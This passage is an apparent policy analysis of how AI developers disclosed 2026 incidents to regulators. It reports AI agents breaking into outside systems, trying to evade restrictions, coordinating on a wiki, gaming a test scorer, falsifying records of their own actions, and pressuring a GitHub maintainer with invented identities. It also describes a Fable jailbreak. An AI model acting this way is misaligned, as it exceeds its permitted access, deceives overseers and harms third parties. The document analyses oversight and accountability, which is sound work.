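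On 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. The model was again running without its usual cyber safeguards, but this time the institute had deliberately given it internet access. This is the only known incident of the summer that a public body discovered itself.

UK AISI did not have to wait for a company to notice the problem and decide whether to report it, but it was also running the test that went wrong. A public body with direct access to a model should have to report its own accidents to someone.

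The incidents also disrupted testing. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, the kind of access that government testers depend on, but has since resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the conditions for testers, including sealed environments, explicit limits on what the model may interact with, and live monitoring that can end a run.

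### DseWiki

DseWiki is a German website where software developers once shared notes. It had received about twenty edits in the ten years before 11 May, when agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems began using it to leave messages for one another. According to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, 3,103 agents had made 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 2 July. They stored results and exchanged answers, and some tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site.

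Four outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on Friday 4 September. The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks and had kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

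On Monday 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but declined to say when. If the report arrived in August, OpenAI was telling its regulator about something it was keeping from the public, roughly as confidential reporting should work, but if it arrived on 5 or 6 September, the researchers had forced the company to report.

Press accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI reported the episode. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, says in passing that OpenAI did not. Regnier's confirmation that it did is better evidence, because it came from the body that received the report. Euractiv was citing its own article from earlier that month, and may have repeated a claim that was true when first published but had since become outdated. If so, OpenAI filed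 its report only around the time the researchers published.

OpenAI explained its silence by saying it had classified the two episodes differently. It treated Hugging Face as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures. It considered the wiki an instance of misalignment, meaning a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend, and similar to examples it had already shared. The company argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

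The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a standard, the Code of Practice, but accepts that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. That seems fair for most of the posts, which did little harm. The attempts to exploit the site's weaknesses come closer to a cybersecurity breach, although it is unclear how far they got. The company may have been right that it owed no report, but the AI Office would have wanted to know that thousands of OpenAI's agents had spent seven weeks coordinating on a stranger's website.

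### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download software written in the Ruby language. On 12 May its operators suspended new registrations for four days in response to what looked like an attack, and they removed more than 500 malicious files. They noticed the activity promptly but did not publicly connect it with OpenAI.

On 11 September, independent researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that OpenAI was investigating the claims. The company confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but told the news agency AFP that they did so only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information, according to The Brussels Times. It could not confirm that they had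 tried to exploit any flaws.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Whether OpenAI had to file one depends on which account of the agents' actions is right. If they were only fetching public information, it is hard to identify a serious incident. If they caused the attack that closed registrations for four days, there is a good argument that this was a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day reporting deadline would then run from when OpenAI learned or reasonably suspected that its models were involved, a date it has not disclosed.

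Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly. The RubyGems case fits this, but the wiki report is evidence against it, since OpenAI filed that report even though the legal case for doing so was weak. A simpler explanation for both is that OpenAI had no consistent rule. On 16 September it announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed further examples.

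The RubyGems case also shows the limits of substituting informal contact for a report. The AI Office could ask OpenAI questions, but the company had no four-week deadline for an update and did not have to produce a root cause analysis. Outsiders can check little about the contact, because nobody has published what OpenAI told the office or when.

### Meta, Google and the cases nobody has named

Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Both developers confirmed the incidents. Public records do not show which governments either company told, or when, although Britain's ICO has made enquiries with Meta. The Brussels Times mentions another case at the Chinese developer Moonshot.

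These incidents are probably only a small share of the total. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Many were presumably minor, but each company decides which ones to mention to officials. METR has proposed that companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones.

### Early accounts that later changed

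Both OpenAI and Anthropic had to correct or add to what they first published. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in as a "pre-release model". On 28 July it clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The correction matters legally because it is disputed whether the AI Act covers models that never leave the company. If the notice to the Commission used the same description as the first post, the Commission may initially have thought the model was a future product.

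The list of victims also grew. OpenAI's first post named only Hugging Face. A week later the company added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. On 26 August it said the agents had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

OpenAI first said that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. METR also found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. An official who knew only OpenAI's first account might have worried about models stealing data and missed the problem of hundreds of agents organising themselves.

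Anthropic's account became less flattering. In July it attributed its incidents mainly to a badly configured test, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had behaved recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis.

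That is a good excuse, and officials should want companies to keep making early disclosures that may turn out to be wrong. But a single early notice is not enough. The Code of Practice requires updates and a final report, while a company that only phones an official has no duty to call again when the facts change. The risk of a penalty may slow reporting, however. Regnier stressed in September that reports must be accurate, and a cautious lawyer could take that as a reason to wait until the investigation is finished.

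### What METR could not investigate

METR's investigation is the most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face break-in, but it does not establish what OpenAI knew before July or whom it told. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their work therefore did not cover the agents' activity during training in May or OpenAI's own investigation.

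OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and was not asked to confirm the claims in it.

METR knew that a report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A regulator that can demand documents has less reason to consider this risk, because it does not need an invitation.

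### The AI Office's formal questions

On 1 September, a month after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, Regnier confirmed that the office had sent formal requests to more than thirty AI providers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act that requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

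Virkkunen did not name the recipients in a speech on the subject in Dublin five days later. Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Commission was investigating both over the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) repeats the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but did not verify it. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the batch that Regnier confirmed. Law firms said that batch was aimed at companies that had not taken part in informal talks, a description that does not fit OpenAI.

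The AI Office reportedly sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, but Euronews did not report what was missing. A company making voluntary disclosures chooses which questions to answer, and an investigator usually wants to ask different ones. One obvious gap in the published accounts is that neither company has explained in detail who in its management knew what before July. OpenAI had kept those questions outside METR's investigation.

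No public record shows how either company replied or whether the Commission has reached a finding. The dispute over whether the Act's research exemption covers such tests is also unresolved. Even if the exemption covers unreleased prototypes, it is harder to apply to the other models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, was already on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than customers get. Anthropic describes some of the models in its incidents as production models.

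The Commission also appears to have kept up its informal contact after making the formal requests. A spokesperson told Euractiv in September that it was talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

### What American agencies knew

The public record clearly shows that the White House knew about the Hugging Face break-in within days, but it does not clearly show this for any other part of the US government. On 23 July an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). It is not public whether OpenAI gave the briefing or whether the briefing came before the company's announcement.

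No public record shows what CAISI, CISA or the National Security Agency learned, although CAISI had testing agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's technical report names its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies among those it worked with, but no government body. The report also omits the European Commission, which did receive a notice, so OpenAI could have told CAISI everything on 20 July and left that out of the report too.

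CAISI was poorly placed to tell the public itself because its publications were still suspended. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director to resign after only days in the job, Hindustan Times reports, and in November the office still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press. A White House memo on national security in June also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. A developer with an urgent warning could reasonably have wondered whether CAISI was still the right office to call.

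OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim with each one.

After news of the Hugging Face break-in became public, fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about it, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it. These legal inquiries do not show that OpenAI had told the states anything before the news broke.

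It is also unknown whether any developer filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services, because such reports are confidential. Most of the incidents probably did not qualify, because nobody died or was injured.

The Hugging Face incident may be an exception, because California's definition also covers some deception by models that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. METR found that OpenAI's agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI could argue, and may well be right, that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its safety staff, and that such small changes did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. But the state could judge that argument only if it knew about the falsifications, and the public cannot find out whether it did.

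### How the news reached officials

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission within days of understanding that their models had broken into other organisations. This is a success for contact with governments, and for Anthropic's three incidents it was also the first news that anyone outside the company and its partners could have had. Finding the incidents took longer. The victim discovered the Hugging Face break-in, another company's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and the January case was found during preparations for an outside investigation. Only the alert of 19 July came from a developer's routine monitoring, and by then Hugging Face had already published.

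Officials who want to hear about the next incident sooner might therefore do better to ask how a company searches its test records than to ask for more frequent meetings. After July, they could usefully have asked each developer how many past test runs it had checked for unintended internet access. Anthropic could have given a number, and any developer that had checked none would have had to say so.

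The DseWiki and RubyGems incidents raise a different problem, because the public did not learn what OpenAI knew about them until outsiders had investigated. As far as the public record shows, news of the RubyGems incident reached the AI Office only after independent researchers had published their findings, and the same may be true of DseWiki. In both cases the agents had left traces on public websites that anyone could examine. Outsiders have no comparable way to discover an incident that stays inside a developer's network, or one whose victim never notices.

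## How anyone can tell whether a promise was kept

An official who has heard nothing from a developer for three months cannot tell whether the developer had no incident, hid one, or had one without noticing it, as Anthropic did in January 2026.

### Why silence should give bad news away, and often doesn't

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, argued that silence should be informative. Suppose an inspector privately gives every AI developer a safety score from 0 to 100, which the developer can publish or withhold but cannot fake. If customers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. Customers then lower their guess for the silent ones to 25, so developers between 25 and 50 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain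 by publishing. If it worked for AI incidents, officials could infer that a developer that stayed silent had an incident to hide.

The argument holds only if customers know that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. In his model, the inspector never visited some developers, and those developers cannot prove that they have no score. A developer with a bad score can therefore withhold it and claim to have none.

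The mathematics is short. Let *q* be the share of developers that have a score, and let *x* be the value that customers put on a silent developer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer publishes only if its score is above *x*. The silent group therefore consists of developers without a score, who average ½, and developers with scores below *x*, who average *x*/2. Customers are right on average when

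*x* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qx* × *x*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qx*],

which simplifies to *qx*² + 2(1 − *q*)*x* − (1 − *q*) = 0. If half of the developers have a score, *x* is 0.41, so everyone with a score below 41 keeps quiet. If nine in ten have one, *x* falls to 0.24. If all of them do, it falls to zero, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result.

AI incidents are much closer to Dye's case, because in most quarters a developer has no incident to report and cannot easily prove that it had none. An official who wants to learn something from a developer's silence therefore needs to be more confident that the developer has looked for incidents.

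### What a silent quarter is worth

Suppose Calder, the fictional developer, has an incident in 20% of quarters and reports half of these incidents. Out of 100 quarters, 20 have an incident and Calder reports 10. It reports nothing in the other 90, but 10 of those also had an incident, so the chance that a quarter with no report had an incident is 10/90, or 11%. The official would have guessed 20% before the quarter ended, so the lack of a report is only a little reassuring. If Calder reports 90% of its incidents, it reports nothing in 82 quarters, and only two of those (2.4%) had an incident.

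| Share of incidents reported | Silent quarters in 100 | Silent quarters with an incident | Chance that a silent quarter conceals one | Chance that a silent year conceals at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 11% | 38% |
| 75% | 85 | 5 | 5.9% | 22% |
| 90% | 82 | 2 | 2.4% | 9% |

The last column treats the four quarters as independent. All the rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any real developer.

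The share of incidents that a company reports depends on its honesty and on how well it searches. A perfectly honest company that finds only three-quarters of its incidents belongs in the middle row. That figure has some basis in fact, because Anthropic's first search of its test records, which relied on an AI agent, found three of the four break-ins it now knows about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider second search, in which an initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts and Claude then reviewed them. This search found all four known incidents again, which was a sensible test of the method but an easy one, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

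### Signing for nothing

Suppose Calder has agreed to send CAISI a signed statement within ten days of the end of every quarter, either describing its incidents or declaring that it had none. If the tenth day passes without a statement, the official has a reason to call. The existing promises set no such deadline, so the official can't tell when a company's silence should raise suspicion.

The statement also makes hiding an incident riskier, because Calder can now conceal one only if a named executive signs a falsehood. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, even when no law required the statement, so CAISI would gain a sanction. A lawyer who would advise a client to say nothing would be much more reluctant to let the client sign a false statement.

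An executive who has looked at nothing can honestly declare that "to the best of my knowledge" nothing happened, so accepting that wording would give companies a reason not to look. A better statement would specify how many test runs had possible internet access, how many of them the company checked and by what method. The official would then know that Calder had looked, so Calder could not conceal an incident by seeming not to have looked, as a silent company can in Dye's model. If this raised Calder's reporting rate from 50% to 90%, the chance of a concealed incident would fall from 11% to 2.4%. Nobody has tried such a scheme with AI developers, so the size of the effect is a guess.

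Even a sincere statement can be wrong. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a misconfigured test rather than to misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that it could have been handled better. A company that signs a statement would therefore also need a duty to correct it. The closest thing in current law is California's confidential summary of risks from internal use, which is normally due every three months whatever has happened.

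### Scoring companies from what they publish

The easiest check is to compare what companies publish with what they promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) for the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year late. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company earned a point only if it had itself published adequate evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

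The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The four indicators on information sharing also average 53%, but they differ enormously:

| Indicator | Companies with the point, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
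| Shares information with governments | 2 |

The two companies that earned the point, OpenAI and Anthropic, did so through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their models for testing. Such an agreement shows that a channel exists but not what a company has sent through it. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would now earn the point for the agreements they signed in May 2026. That would double the score to 25%, even if no message to an official had been made public.

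A score of zero is just as hard to interpret. The researchers counted only the sharing of non-public information, and a company can hardly prove it shared such information by publishing it. They acknowledge that some companies may not be free to disclose what they have told a government. They gave no credit for testimony to Congress or responses to investigations. The figure of two in sixteen is therefore good evidence that the public cannot check this promise, but much weaker evidence that fourteen companies broke it.

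Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. For contact with governments, the report could list the date of each meeting and the agency involved. This would reveal little to a spy, and an agency could object if the list included a meeting that never happened.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. A panel of seven graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. In the July edition, Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and no other company got better than a D+. According to the institute's two-page summary, these top three got higher grades for information sharing, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Meta got a D+ and the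 other five got a D or D-.

Yet the institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. The information-sharing grade combines ten indicators, so a developer can evidently earn a B- without a firm promise to tell a government about a dangerous model.

The index also shows how much a reader of public documents can miss. Its researchers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, and OpenAI's agents had been using DseWiki for three weeks. The panel could not consider either because the companies had not disclosed them, and Anthropic did not yet know about the break-ins.

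### What METR saw that the public did not

A reviewer with access to confidential documents can check whether the public version represents them fairly. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way, beginning with a 2025 pilot for which it received both redacted and unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

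The October 2026 review examined the risk that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that this risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

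Anthropic withheld some examples in the full report from the public version, and these led the reviewers to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was the most important finding for anyone who relies on public documents, because even a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable an impression and had no way to correct it.

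Anthropic's redactions may still have been justified, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. The public report also discloses bad news, including an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A report due every few months gives a company an occasion to disclose such episodes even when none of them alone would have prompted an announcement.

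The review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning against Anthropic's evidence but could not look for evidence the company had left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, though it did neither. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic commented, but they did not change any of their conclusions.

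METR had much better access for its next review, published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

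That disagreement affects promises to governments. A clause such as "Calder will notify CAISI when a model crosses the threshold" lets Calder decide when notice is due. If outside experts could reasonably reach a different decision from the same data, Calder might stay silent in good faith while a reviewer believed it had broken its promise. A better clause would also require Calder to notify CAISI when an outside reviewer thinks a model has plausibly crossed the threshold.

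Anthropic used its right to redact this second review. METR had negotiated the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it stated that some of the most important findings were redacted. The public therefore has METR's conclusions about risk but not all the evidence for them. But regulators now know that the evidence exists, and the AI Office, for example, could formally request it from Anthropic.

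### Auditors without a rulebook

The most useful check is to compare a list of Calder's incidents with a list of its messages to governments and look for gaps. Outsiders cannot do this because both lists are private, but the external auditors that the Accord calls for could if they had access to Calder's files.

An auditor would still need a rule to audit against. An accountant can check whether Calder's books balance, but can't certify that a company shared information "as appropriate". The White House timetable makes this harder, because companies must hire their auditors before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Those standards also concern controls on models, so a company could pass an audit against them without ever having shared information with a government.

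### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with access to a developer's staff and systems comparable to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will give outsiders similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects them to observe models during training, follow release decisions, question employees and verify that it is keeping its safety commitments.

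Anthropic adds that these evaluators can report incidents, but also that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. For contact with governments, the reporting rules matter most. Suppose an evaluator at Calder learns that a model has broken into a hospital supplier's network. If the evaluator may call CISA immediately, the government no longer depends on Calder to be candid, but it depends on Calder as much as before if the contract requires the company's permission first.

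An evaluator who moved between teams at OpenAI might have told its leaders about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the evaluator had read the relevant messages in time.

METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that so few people can manage this. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with what an employee can read. He is right if they try to read everything, but they would do better to test the company's own searches by hiding records of a few staged incidents among the real ones and counting how many the company finds. Six people could do that, and it would give officials an estimate of the reporting rate to replace the made-up figure in the arithmetic above.

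### Is Accenture independent enough?

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. On 18 September, the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions, which are that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds.

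Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two agreed a partnership in December 2025. Accenture's evaluators would be examining a product that their colleagues help to sell. Direct payment is less clearly a breach because a fixed fee does not depend on the findings, but an evaluator that hopes to renew its contract has an obvious reason to be lenient.

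Accenture still has two advantages. With annual revenue of around $70 billion, it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, which many small testing firms could not. It can also hire people by the hundred, which would answer Krell's complaint. But its size does not make it impartial, and the joint business is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. Four weeks later, its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, which covers its own costs and will publish its results. It also named SecureBio as an evaluator and reported early talks with Hugging Face. According to the post, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally.

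METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it has critics too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because people who know enough to examine a frontier developer have often worked with people at one. Anthropic wants funding for evaluators to come eventually from governments or a common pool. This would solve the payment problem, but the developer could still choose its own examiner and end the arrangement. An evaluator that only a public body could appoint or dismiss would be much more independent than Accenture or METR is now.

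### Whistleblowers

Employees can see inside a company without being granted special access. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major releases, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson as calling such resignations "something of a cliché".

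Robinson's warning was about culture, so an official could not use it to tell whether OpenAI had kept a particular promise, but might well ask Robinson what the safety reports left out. Whistleblowers are most useful when they give a public body something specific to request, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a document.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a confidential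 channel for them.

These protections don't reliably cover people who report a broken voluntary promise. If Calder promised to tell CAISI about break-ins and then didn't, it would not necessarily have broken any law, so an engineer who disclosed this might have no protection. The engineer's contract may also discourage disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but undermined by the company's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise it. The institute also told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. Developers could close much of the gap by promising in writing that no confidentiality agreement prevents staff from telling a government about an incident.

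### Asking the recipient

If a company claims to have told a public body something, that body can confirm it. The European Commission did so for both Hugging Face and DseWiki, but a confirmation without a date, like the one for DseWiki, is of limited use.

A regulator could publish a receipt for each report, listing only the company, the date and the kind of event. Readers could then check a particular company's claim to have reported, which California's anonymous yearly summaries will not let them do.

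Confirmation is worth much more when the public body has its own evidence. In July, during a test run by UK AISI, Mythos 5 attacked a real project on the software site GitHub. The model submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The institute and Anthropic both published analyses on 23 October. The institute found that the model often continued even after it had repeatedly received information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

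Anthropic could not have blamed everything on a confusing test, because the institute had the transcripts and could have contradicted it. No official had such transcripts for the break-ins that happened in the companies' own tests. The only remaining check was that outsiders might discover them, as researchers did when they found the agents' traces on DseWiki and linked OpenAI to RubyGems. These researchers don't work for anyone the developer can influence, but in both cases they published months after the event.

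### Whether a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive.

This rule can cover voluntary promises. No law required American companies to join Safe Harbor or its successor, Privacy Shield, under which they promised the US Commerce Department that they would protect Europeans' data. But the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. If Calder's website stated that it "reports every serious incident to CAISI" and Calder did not, the FTC could bring a very similar case.

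Most of the real promises would be harder to enforce. Calder could argue that it made its promise to the White House, not to consumers, although advertising the promise to customers would weaken that argument. It could also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of what its maker tells CAISI. That is plausible for someone who wants help with a cover letter, but less so for a hospital or a bank. Vague wording such as "aims to" would still be Calder's best defence.

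The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order. Investor lawsuits may become a more serious threat, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and securities law allows investors to sue over material falsehoods in the offering documents.

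California's SB 53 provides a more direct remedy. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under the statute, and forbids materially misleading statements about whether it has done so. The attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that the violation mattered to any consumer. But companies can respond by promising less in the document that the law covers. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* may be harder for the state to enforce.

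Tom's Guide reported shortly after the signing of the Accord that the FTC had opened an industry-wide probe into AI labs. That description does not specify the conduct under examination, so it is not yet evidence that the commission is checking promises to governments. In an earlier inquiry, in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

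For that inquiry the commission used section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it demand written answers from companies it has not accused of anything. If it used the same power in the new probe, it could require every developer to list its incidents, when it discovered each one, and when it told each public body. The commission could then ask CAISI and the other recipients for their own records and compare them with the developers' answers.

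## Pressure, dependence and weak capacity on both sides

Regular contact between AI developers and governments, unlike an FTC inquiry, has no rules about what officials may demand or how a company can contest a demand, so its outcome depends heavily on which side needs the other more. In 2026, the US government showed that it could force a model off the market in one evening. But the office that tests the models had a tiny budget, no statutory basis and little say in that decision.

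### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of security partners. The US government and UK AISI had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

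Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had persuaded Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

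Anthropic was not prepared for this, despite nearly two years of testing with the government. The letter did not detail the security concern, and officials at first described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials told Axios that the company had failed to honour the executive order of 2 June, and a source familiar with their thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to treat Amazon's finding as a real problem. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused. It is unclear what the order required on 12 June, because officials did not finish the framework for carrying it out until the end of July.

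The technical case for the shutdown looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much less capable ones, could produce the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but this is a developer's evidence about its own product. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was not publishing at the time, so the public learned its verdict from Anthropic.

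The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had promised much more contact with the government. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, records an agreement "to inform the US government of any malicious activity". Anthropic also promised early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. It said it "will" notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse.

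This is firmer than anything about notification in Anthropic's safety framework or in the Accord, and it took a shutdown to get it. It still has no deadline, and it covers people misusing a model but not a model misbehaving on its own, the problem that came to light in July.

### GPT-5.6 and the word "approve"

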